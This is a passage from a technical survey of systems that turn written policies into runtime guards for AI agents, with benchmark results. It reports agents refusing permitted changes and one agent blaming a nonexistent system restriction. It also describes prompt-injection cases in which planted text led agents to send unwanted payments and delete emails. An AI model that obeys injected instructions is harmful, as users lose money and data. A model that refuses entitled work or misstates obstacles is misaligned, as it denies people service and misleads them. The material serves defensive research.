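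The model turns the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the cabin is basic economy. This is a forbidden rule, which blocks a call while its condition holds. The compiler also produces preconditions, which block a call until something has happened, such as the customer's confirmation. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through. The model can only complete the phrase "block when", and fixed code determines the rule type from the completed phrase. In an earlier version, the model had more freedom and sometimes wrote rules that blocked exactly what the policy allowed.

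At run time, the gate takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. Each confirmation covers one attempted change, so the agent must ask again before the next one.

### A rule that blocked its own remedy

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the retail department's only tools for authentication. Under this rule, the agent could never have authenticated anyone, and every retail conversation would have failed.

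A reviewer could easily approve such a rule, because it sounds just like the policy. The compiler finds the fault without interpreting either text. With *T* for the tools that a rule guards, *π* for its condition, and Enable[*π*] for the tools that can satisfy the condition, it applies one operation:

*T* ← *T* \ Enable[*π*]

This removes the two authentication tools from the rule and leaves it guarding ten others. Four of the 53 retail candidates had this fault.

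### What was wrong with the candidates

The other structural checks also compare lists of names. For example, to find a condition that reads an argument the tool does not have, the compiler compares the condition's arguments with the tool's. If they have none in common, it removes the tool from the rule. The table shows what happened to the candidates.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates from five attempts | 79 | 53 |
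| Blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that the department does not have | 5 | 0 |
| Guards every tool, and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Structurally faulty, total | 29 | 7 |
| Rejected by the vote | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules in force | 10 | 5 |

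Some rows overlap because repaired candidates went on to the vote. The compiler repaired five of the 29 faulty airline candidates and rejected the other 24. In retail, it repaired five and rejected two. One of the airline faults would have required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status. The compiler rejected no candidates for naming a nonexistent tool, so a check for invented names would have found none of these faults.

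The faulty share was 37% in airline and 13% in retail, but these figures count repeated mistakes more than once. For instance, five of the eight airline candidates with the wrong arguments attached the insurance condition to the tool for changing flights. That may be one misreading that recurred across the five attempts.

In a second, more direct test of what the checks prevent, Yu, Kim and Choi generated new candidates for both policies and compiled them with and without the checks. With all the checks on, the compiler produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With the checks off, it produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could not function, and five retail rules, three of which could not function. More than half of the unchecked rules for each policy were therefore useless or harmful, though two policies are too few to predict the share for a third.

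A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. The candidates above came from gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own computers. When a much larger commercial model drafted the airline rules, six of its 91 candidates read arguments that the tools lacked. Another of its rules required authentication, but the airline has no tool for that, so the rule would have refused every call to all 14 tools. It got through compilation, but the gate repeats most of the checks when it loads a rule file, and it dropped the rule at that point. These repeated checks also protect against some mistakes that people make when they edit the file by hand.

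Agents succeeded in 47.6% of airline runs with the small model's rules, 46.4% with the larger model's, and 42.8% with 16 rules written by hand. With only 50 tasks, a moderate difference between the two models could have gone unnoticed.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still reverse the policy's meaning. The telecoms policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

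NOMOS looks for such errors by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent that had no gate. It counts how many calls each rule would have refused in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. The gate is deterministic, so the replay needs no language model. The reversed rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the other.

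This is the only error that the replay flagged. NOMOS flags a rule when it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls, and Yu, Kim and Choi cite this case to explain the threshold. In the airline tasks, the rules refused five of six bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes in successful runs, mostly because the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation. An agent with a live gate could ask the customer again, so a high refusal rate does not always mean that a rule is wrong.

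A rule with a lower rate can also be wrong. The same tool changes flights and cabins, and the basic economy rule blocks both changes, although the policy allows cabin changes even for basic economy tickets. In the successful runs that Yu, Kim and Choi examined, the rule blocked 15 calls, all of which tried to change only the cabin. At least four of those calls were blocked wrongly. In the other 11, the agent may have broken a different part of the policy.

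The replay did not flag this rule. Comparing it with the developers' hand-written rules didn't reveal the problem either, because those rules contained the same mistake and gave the same result for all 228 airline refusals in the recorded conversations. The developers found the mistake by showing refused calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checking its objections against the transcripts. The model was often wrong about the facts, but it was useful here because it worked from the policy rather than from either set of rules.

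### Fewer violations, and fewer changes

Yu, Kim and Choi ran each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times, with gemma-4-26B as the agent. They used the hand-written rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, to count violations among the calls that changed data.

| | Changes attempted or made | Violations | Successful runs | Successful runs without a violation |
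|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Airline, gate | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Retail, gate | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The first column counts only calls that reached the tools, not those the gate refused. The violation rates without a gate depend on how one reads the confirmation rule. If a single "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, they fall to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail, still much higher than the 2.6% and 5.3% with the gate under the same reading.

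On the airline tasks, the gate blocked 226 calls and the agent made a third as many changes as before, which makes the rise in successful runs harder to interpret. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. Kang and colleagues counted 24 airline tasks out of 50 in which the correct outcome is a refusal, so an agent that never changed anything could score close to 48%. The gate clearly prevented forbidden changes, but these results do not show that it helped customers who were entitled to a change.

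The retail results are better evidence that an agent can keep working under the rules. The agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it, while violations fell by almost four-fifths. Its overall success rate fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

The confirmation rule caused 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the retail ones. In one airline run, the customer approved a booking, but the tool rejected the agent's first call because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking the customer again, and the gate refused the call because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then told the customer that a system restriction prevented the booking and transferred the conversation to a person. Yu, Kim and Choi defend the rule because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. That precaution is reasonable, but the agent only needed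 to ask the customer to confirm again.

### Attacks, and the cost on Slack

AgentDojo supplies attacks but no written policy, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. In banking, the compiler produced three rules: the agent may send money only to someone the user has named or who appears in the account's history, a new password must come from the user, and the user must have asked for a change.

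Without the gate, 46.5% of the banking attacks succeeded. With it, none of 288 did, even though the agent tried to make the attacker's call in 122 of them. But in eight cases the attacker's text led the agent to pay someone already in the account's history. AgentDojo does not count this as a successful attack because the payment did not achieve the attacker's goal, but the user still lost the money. The third rule did not block these payments because it treats any payment to a known recipient as one the user requested. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and cost $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of that in four payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

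The cost in ordinary work varied enormously among the settings.

| Setting | Attack success, no gate → gate | Benign utility, no gate → gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

One repair accounts for much of the loss on Slack. At first, the compiler guarded several Slack tools with the condition `recipient_unknown`, which reads an argument named `recipient`. The tools for posting to a channel or inviting a user have no such argument. In the AgentDojo version of the gate, a forbidden rule never fires if its argument is missing, so the rule did nothing for these tools, even though it looked sensible in the file. Attackers' calls went through in 15 of 105 cases.

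An additional check detected the mismatch and substituted a broader condition that blocks any channel, person or link the user did not name. This stopped all 15, but benign utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to look up, such as an article a colleague posted. Because the user did not name the article's link, the gate blocks it just as it would block a link planted by an attacker.

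At 14.3%, a company would lose little more by keeping the agent off Slack. A less restrictive rule might also accept targets from records that the operator maintains, as FORGE's policy did. Yu, Kim and Choi mention this possibility but did not test it. Attackers may be able to write to some of those records, so the operator would have to choose carefully which ones the rule trusts.

### Faults that pass every check

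The structural checks test one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that block each other. In an invented example, one rule blocks order lookups until the customer is authenticated, and another blocks authentication until the agent has looked up the order. Both rules pass the checks because neither blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition, but together they prevent the agent from ever authenticating the customer or looking up the order. Yu, Kim and Choi confirm that the gate will load a pair of rules with this fault.

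The checks also can't detect when a condition differs in meaning from the policy. One clause in the office policy made deleting an email depend on whether the assistant had sent it, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In eight tests, Llama followed an attacker's instructions and deleted 37 of the user's emails in total. In the travel tests, the same loose condition let an attacker add a calendar event because the user had asked the agent to send an email.

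Another compilation of the same travel policy had produced a stricter calendar rule, which would have blocked that event. Because compilations can vary, an operator who changes one paragraph and recompiles the policy may also get different rules from the unchanged paragraphs. Comparing the old and new rule files would reveal the differences, and the policy sentence stored with each rule would help a reviewer judge them.

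A missing rule is the hardest fault to notice. The compiler proposed rules from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the 12 in retail. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two requirements that no compiled rule covered. One concerned where the agent may send a refund, and the other forbade exchanging an item for the same item. Valid formatting is also a poor guide to whether access-control rules are accurate. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that forcing a model to write in a valid format left the share of sentences it translated exactly at about 44%.

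People therefore still decide which conditions the model can choose from and write the code behind each one. For the Slack, travel and office tests, the developers added two conditions after seeing what kinds of attack AgentDojo contains, which makes the low attack rates there less convincing than the τ²-Bench results. The developers published the compiled rules but not the compiler or the code behind the conditions. An outsider can see that a rule uses `cancellation_ineligible`, for example, but cannot check how the gate calculates it.

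### ToolGuard: code that must pass tests

Two other systems, ToolGuard and VeriGuard, let the model write code, which can express more than a fixed list of conditions but is harder to check. ToolGuard checks the code with tests, and VeriGuard adds mathematical proofs.

| System | What the model writes | How software checks it | Model needed at run time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Rules from a fixed list of conditions | Compares names and replays old conversations | No |
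| ToolGuard | Python code and tests | Runs the tests | No |
| VeriGuard | Python code, tests and formal conditions | Runs the tests and attempts a proof | Yes, to read the facts |

Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM describe ToolGuard in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. A model first finds the policy passages that apply to each tool and writes example requests that comply with or break them. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes a guard for each tool, revising the code until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

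The first step can leave out part of the policy. GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages in the airline policy, and 88% of those it selected were correct. Its combined score for these two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers added unrelated retail policies to the document. Zwerdling and colleagues consider omissions more serious than wrong selections because a reviewer can more easily delete a wrong passage than notice a missing one.

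The researchers wrote 61 tests of their own to measure the finished code. Separate tests matter because a model may repeat its own mistakes in the tests it writes. The guards passed an average of 82% of the tests when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had. In many of the failures, the guard should have allowed a request, but faulty code stopped the guard from finishing.

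ToolGuard also raised an agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks. But in all 22, the customer wanted something the policy forbade, so the test could not reveal the excessive refusals that Kang and colleagues later found on tasks that called for a change. Those refusals may occur partly because the released software differs from the design. The IBM paper describes guards that can check the conversation for a customer's consent, but Kang and colleagues found that the public code does not give the conversation to the guards.

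ToolGuard's developers expect people to review the model's work, so they kept the two steps separate to let someone correct the passages and examples before the model writes any code, according to the software's PyPI download page, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes how to use ToolGuard in Langflow, a tool for building agents. The integration saves time by storing the generated code and reusing it in later runs, but if the policy changes and nobody regenerates the code, the old guards will stay in force.

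### VeriGuard: proofs about generated code

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, go a step further. A model writes a policy function in Python, together with formal statements of what must be true before and after the function runs. A program named Nagini then tries to prove that the function satisfies them:

{*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}

This means that if the conditions *C*pre hold when the function *p* starts, the conditions *C*post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.

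Suppose a function must deny every refund above 100 dollars. Tests might try refunds of 99, 101 and 500 dollars, while a proof would cover every possible amount. But if the company's limit is 50 dollars and the model wrote 100 in both the function and the formal conditions, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore rely on the user to check the conditions. VeriGuard can prompt the user to clarify ambiguous requests, but if nobody is available, it uses the most plausible interpretation.

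On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 51.9% to zero. A model judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks with the judge, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. To reach 63.3%, VeriGuard stopped the offending tool call, told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan. When VeriGuard only stopped the call, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks.

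When the researchers built the system up one stage at a time, the model's first draft reduced the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the next two stages, which resolved ambiguities and ran tests, brought it to zero. They added the proof after that, so these attacks can't show what it adds. It might still catch a rare error that would matter in use, but measuring that would require harder cases.

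VeriGuard's decisions also depend on a model at run time. Before the proved function can check an action, a language model must fill in its arguments from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text includes one email recipient's address but only the name of the other, Dona Jhonson. The expected output gives the second address as `dona@example.com`, which appears nowhere in the text. A proved rule about recipients would then check an address that the model had guessed, and the agent might send the message to a different one.

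## Access-control policies drafted by language models

NOMOS limits the model to a fixed list of conditions, and VeriGuard has it write Python. A model can also write rules in an access-control language, which specifies who may do what to which data. Companies already run software that enforces such rules, and Amazon sells a service that drafts them for agents. After a few automatic corrections, nearly all drafts load without errors, but some grant more access than the written requirement allows, and this kind of mistake is hard to notice.

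### How Cedar and Rego decide

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed the policy language Cedar. Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids certain requests. A request has a principal (the user or program asking), an action, a resource, and a context with further details, such as the arguments of a tool call. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar decides as follows:

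1. If any forbid rule matches, refuse the request.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, allow it.
3. Otherwise, refuse it.

The order of the rules makes no difference. In this policy, the first rule is a shortened version of AWS's own example, and the second is invented:

```
permit (principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.hasTag("username") &&
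       principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
       context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.productType == "gift_card" };
```

Suppose John's agent requests a $450 refund for a pair of headphones. The permit rule matches and the forbid rule does not, so Cedar allows the refund. If the agent then requests a refund of the same amount for a gift card, both rules match and Cedar denies it, because a matching forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules.

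Even a rule this short can differ from its requirement. AWS's documentation gives the limit as "$500 or less", but the code uses `< 500`, so John's agent could not refund exactly $500.

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, the engine inside the Kubernetes checker Gatekeeper. It is more flexible than Cedar, but the policy author has to decide how rules named `allow` and `deny` combine and has to make refusal the default. If the author forgets the line `default allow := false`, the result for a request that matches no rule is "undefined", which the application may treat as permission.

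### From a sentence to a rule at the gateway

Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service's rule layer in March. The layer works at a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Once an operator attaches a policy, the gateway refuses every call that the policy does not permit. It also hides from the agent any tool that the policy would always refuse.

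Administrators can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in plain English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how a language model translates the English into Cedar. A validator then checks the draft against a schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments and is generated by AWS's software from the tools' descriptions. This catches rules that name a nonexistent tool or argument. Next, a program called Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a mathematical formula and looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses the results to correct its draft.

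The administrator receives each draft with the sentence it came from and a list of findings. AWS's *list_policy_generation_assets* describes a draft labelled "valid" as ready to use, but AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* recommends that people review drafts and test them in log-only mode, in which the gateway records a rule's decisions without enforcing them. The service requires neither step. AWS's *CreatePolicy* shows that a new rule takes effect at once unless the administrator selects log-only mode. By default, any analyser finding blocks the rule's creation, but the administrator can turn this off.

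A Cedar rule at this gateway has access to less information than the airline gates had. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it can read the call's arguments and the identity claims in the user's login token, such as a username or role. AWS notes that the model supplies the arguments but cannot alter the token. If a rule allowed refunds only on orders less than 30 days old and took the order's age from the arguments, the gateway would check whatever age the agent wrote, whereas the airline gates looked up the booking time in the database.

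AWS's newer language, Dogwood, partly fills this gap because its rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session and their results. A bank could use it to allow a transfer only if an identity check on the same account had succeeded in the past 15 minutes. InfoQ (2026) cautions that such policies are meaningless without a trustworthy log of the earlier calls and results.

Translation can also force a choice that the written policy left open. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank rule that blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The written rule does not specify whether failed transfers count, and the generated rule counts every attempt. If a $30,000 transfer failed and the agent tried again, the attempts would total $60,000, so the gateway would block the second one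 even though no money had moved. AWS considers this the safer reading for a cap, but advises policy writers to state which reading they mean.

The software sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express, such as a ban on weekend wire transfers, because policies in the language cannot test for the day of the week. Without this step, the model might produce a policy that passed validation but enforced something different from the original rule. AWS also warns that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant", and leaves that judgement to the person responsible for the document.

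### Any nurse instead of the assigned nurse

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Apple researchers Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) measured how often a model's drafts lose part of a requirement. For the baseline, they gave Claude each of 372 access rules from a public collection with a single prompt asking for Rego code. They then ran the same model in a pipeline that split the work into steps.

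The pipeline first had the model extract six parts from each rule: the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. It checked these parts against a list of the organisation's valid terms, and the model then used them to write the policy in Rego. Next, the pipeline ran a compiler and a linter, which looks for common coding faults, and returned any errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction. Finally, it generated and ran tests. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed the linter, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse.

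| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules for which it produced code | 77 of 372 | 206 of 372 |
| Correct, out of all rules | 57 (15.3%) | 187 (50.3%) |
| Correct, out of the 77 that both attempted | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |
| Ownership conditions kept | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status conditions kept | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Prohibitions written correctly | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The pipeline produced more than three times as many correct policies as the single prompt, but 117 of the 130 additional policies were for rules on which the single prompt had returned no code. On rules where both produced code, the pipeline's share of correct policies was about 17 percentage points higher.

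The last three rows of the table cover those 77 shared rules. With the single prompt, three of the five policies that needed an ownership condition, such as "their own records", lost it (60%), and four of the nine that needed a status condition, such as "pending", lost that (44%). With so few policies, the true rates could be quite different.

One of the paper's illustrations is a rule about "the assigned nurse" that becomes a rule about any nurse. A full version of the faulty draft might look like this:

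```
allow if {
    input.subject.role == "nurse"
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.type == "patient_record"
}
```

Suppose a hospital requires that only a patient's assigned nurse can read the patient's record, but a model drafts a policy that lets any nurse read it. The draft lacks a line such as `input.resource.assigned_nurse == input.subject.id`. If the hospital has 200 nurses and 1,000 patients, each with one assigned nurse, the requirement allows 1,000 combinations of nurse and patient, while the draft allows all 200,000. The draft still compiles and passes the two most obvious tests, in which the assigned nurse can read the record and a receptionist cannot. Only a test with a nurse who isn't assigned to the patient would reveal the mistake.

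Omitting a prohibition can also widen access. For a rule such as "nurses may not change prescriptions", the single prompt often produced a policy that denied requests by default but did not explicitly forbid nurses from changing prescriptions. That policy works on its own, but if the hospital also has a rule that lets all medical staff change prescriptions, nurses can change them too.

The pipeline kept all 14 ownership and status conditions because ordinary code searched the original sentence for such phrases and reported an error if the matching condition was missing. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that the pipeline would keep other conditions. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy have not yet extended the search to limits such as "during business hours", and the search might also miss the word "assigned".

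The pipeline also rejected 166 of the 372 rules for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the collection's annotations identified all three in each. Another 19 produced code that failed at least one check. The tests could also share the code's mistakes, since the pipeline derived both from the same six parts. If the extraction step reduces "the assigned nurse" to "nurse", neither the code nor the tests will check whether the nurse is assigned. The researchers recognise this risk and suggest using separate models for the code and the tests.

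### Reparo: separate models for rules and tests

In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policies, and two separate models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, wrote the tests. The study used 228 public software projects that relied on Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. OpenFGA is a language that derives access from relationships such as team membership.

The models had to work out each project's rules from its code, comments and documentation, without seeing the policy that its developers had written. For example, according to a bookstore project's documentation, publishers can view their own books, and in its code, a book's `owner` field contains the publisher's username. Together, these facts give a rule that software can check by comparing a publisher's username with the book's `owner` field.

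When a policy language's validator rejected a policy, Reparo sent the error message back to the model. The table shows the range of results across the models.

| Language | Policies valid after repair | Decisions that agreed with the tests | Sampled tests that people judged correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cedar | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% | 93.1% |
| Rego | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% | 91.5% |
| OpenFGA | 100% | 98.2–99.6% | 96.9% |

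Agreement was lower in Cedar and Rego, probably because the decisions were more complicated. More than a third of the tests in those languages depended on six or more conditions, while 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one.

Faulty tests cannot explain all the disagreements. About 7% of the sampled Cedar tests were faulty, but even the best Cedar policies disagreed with 13.5% of the tests. If every faulty test caused a disagreement, the policies would still have made the wrong decision in roughly 7% of cases. The same calculation for Rego gives about 11%. These figures are rough because people checked only 130 tests per language.

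The true error rates may be higher. When a policy and a test disagreed, Reparo had the model that wrote the test reconsider it and correct it if the evidence supported the policy. Reparo did not recheck tests that agreed with the policy, so it could miss a mistake that appeared in both. Individual test sets also exercised only 56% to 70% of the Cedar rules.

The developers' own policies were no better as a standard, since validators rejected between 41% and 56% of them, depending on the language, although in one project the only fault was a missing configuration file. Mostofa and colleagues found 20 Cedar projects whose policies were all valid and could answer every test request. In those projects, the generated policies made the same decision as the developers' on 84% to 87% of requests.

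Case studies of six projects suggest why the policies differed. Some differences were only in form, as when a model merged several of the developers' rules into one. Others arose because Reparo's search had missed part of a project, so the model left out the rules for that part.

In a photo-sharing application, the developers had let one named user view an album called DoePublicPhotos. The models had not seen the user's name, and the policy they generated let any logged-in user view the album. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a useful generalisation, which is plausible given the album's title. The policy passed all 16 tests, but it would probably have passed even if the developers had meant to admit only that user, because the models that wrote the tests worked from the same evidence.

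### Why excess access goes unreported

Cedar denies requests by default, so if a draft leaves out a permit rule, people who should have access are refused. If it leaves out a forbid rule, or a condition on a permit rule, people who should be refused may get in.

A nurse who is wrongly denied access to a patient's record will call the help desk within minutes. A rule that mistakenly admits every nurse could go unnoticed for years, because it produces no error message, the assigned nurse can work as usual, and the other nurses have little reason to open the record. An agent may be more likely than a nurse to use the extra access, since an attacker could plant instructions in one patient's message to make it fetch another patient's record.

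Log-only mode, like other dry runs, mainly helps find false blocks. Excess access appears in the log only if someone makes a call during the trial that the policy should have blocked, and even then the call is logged as allowed, among thousands of other allowed requests.

Automatic searches for software faults have a similar difficulty. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that a memory fault can crash a program, and the crash shows that something is wrong whatever the program was meant to do. But one user reading another's record is a fault only if the policy forbids it.

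AutoCedar tries to settle the policy's meaning before a model writes the full version. It breaks the requirements into small statements for a reviewer to approve. From these it calculates a floor *F*, the requests that the final policy *P* must allow, and a ceiling *C*, the most that it may allow. A verifier then checks every possible request to confirm that:

*F* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *C*

In a test on 200 requirements with GPT-6-Luna, 178 of AutoCedar's policies allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model drafted policies directly. Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 policies passed every check but were wrong. In 16 of these, the only fault was a floor that required access the reference denied. In two, the only fault was a ceiling that excluded access the reference allowed, and one had both faults. Nearly all the errors that passed verification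 therefore allowed too much access. The study did not test AutoCedar with people approving the statements, so it does not show how many of these errors a human reviewer would have caught.

### What an analyser can find

Cedar has no loops, which makes it practical for software to reason about every possible request instead of testing a sample. AWS gives examples of the faults its analyser can find.

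| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that never applies | The customer's tier must be both Gold and Platinum | Permits nothing |
| A rule that always applies | The order must be for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100 | Permits every request |
| Two rules in conflict | One permits Gold customers' refunds under $100, and another forbids those under $500 | The permit rule has no effect |

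The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. An administrator changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter. The analyser reports that the new version is more permissive. This comparison is especially useful when a model has rewritten a policy that people had already reviewed.

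The nurse rule has none of these faults. It allows some requests, refuses others and conflicts with nothing, so the analyser would not report it. Nor would it report a rule that is only slightly too broad. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that should grant access to `project-data/*` but writes `project-*`, which also covers other resources whose names begin with "project-". In one of AWS's own translations, a rule for users with the permission `payment:process` accepts any text containing that string. If a company also had a permission called `payment:processing-report`, users with that permission could transfer money too.

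An analyser can find a missing condition if somebody has stated that condition separately. In AutoCedar's main example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the verifier returned a request that the policy now wrongly allowed, in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. The verifier could find this request because the separately stated ceiling still included the embargo.

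The separate statement can also be wrong. If a reviewer approves "the user is a band member" instead of "the user is a member of this album's band", the verifier will confirm a policy that lets members of any band download the album. A reviewer is more likely to notice this mistake by considering specific requests, such as one from a member of a different band, than by comparing the code with the sentence. The analyser could produce such a request by comparing the draft with a stricter version, but someone would have to think of the missing condition to write that version.

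## Progent: rules written by a model for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes new rules for each user request. The aim is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current job needs. A bank's general policy has to let the agent pay any legitimate recipient, but the rules for one task could allow payments to a single account. These rules last only for that task, whereas a faulty hospital rule that admits any nurse stays in force until somebody notices it.

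### From a request to a refusal

The model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. It then writes rules that list the tools the task needs and limit their arguments. A fixed program checks every tool call against these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. After a tool returns a result, the model may update the rules.

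In one of Progent's examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple, based on past transactions. Here is a simplified version with invented account numbers:

1. The request does not contain Apple's account number, so the model writes `allow send_money when { true }`, which permits a payment to anyone.
2. The agent calls `get_recipient`, a tool that reads only trusted records, and receives the account number AP-100.
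3. The model replaces its rule with `allow send_money when { recipient == "AP-100" }`.
4. The agent reads a message in which an attacker has planted an order to pay account ZZ-999, and it proposes that payment.
5. The program puts the proposed recipient into the condition. "ZZ-999" does not equal "AP-100", and no other rule allows `send_money`, so the program blocks the call.

The agent receives the reason for the refusal, a reminder of the user's request, and advice to try other tools or arguments. If the attacker's message had arrived before step 3, the payment would have gone through.

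Some tasks need more permissions as they proceed. In another example, a user asks an agent to collect colleagues' hobbies from Slack and post them on the company's website. One colleague has answered with a link to a blog that the request did not mention, so the model has to add permission to open it.

Developers can also write general rules that the model's updates do not change. In tests for the first version of the paper, a ban on deleting databases and running arbitrary database commands stopped every attack on an agent that handled medical records. After a refusal, the agent could rewrite its code and still answer the user's question.

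Only the final check is deterministic. A model writes the rules, so the same request may produce different rules on different days. Writing the rules also takes time. In tests of the first version, the average task took 13.25 seconds, including 4.50 for the agent itself, 7.20 for updating the rules and 0.002 for checking calls against them.

### Results with GPT-4o

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, mainly with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules. The table gives the results from the latest version of the paper.

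| Rules | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 39.9% |
| Written from the request and never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated, with every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated, with a careful person approving new permissions | 0% |

The 0% depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the user would never give the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool and would reject any attempt to add an attacker's account. They did not measure how often real users would act this way. *NOMOS* cites an earlier version of the Progent paper, in which hand-written rules produced the 0%. In that version, the agent completed 76.3% of its tasks with model-generated rules, compared with 79.4% without a defence.

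Updating the rules let fewer attacks through than leaving them unchanged, even when nobody reviewed the updates. The first version of the paper, which reported slightly different totals, shows why. In banking, updates mostly tightened rules that had been too broad, and attack success fell from 9.7% to 2.8%. On Slack, they mostly added permissions that the task turned out to need, and benign utility rose from 61.9% to 90.5%. By comparison, benign utility on Slack was only 14.3% under NOMOS's fixed rules, although the two tests used different models.

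The attack figures leave out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's information could change it instead of planting instructions. But a user can still lose money this way, as the overpriced bookings that got past FORGE showed.

### "Pay the bill"

The *NOMOS* team, which was promoting a competing system, ran Progent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. It used gemma-4-26B both to run the agent and to write the rules. That model is much smaller than those Shi and colleagues recommend. Progent's public code contains no hand-written policies, so the team could test only the automatic version.

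| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks but lowered benign utility by 16.7 points, more than five times the drop in its developers' own test. With so few tasks, the true drop could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 points. The difference in benign utility between Progent and NOMOS could be due to chance.

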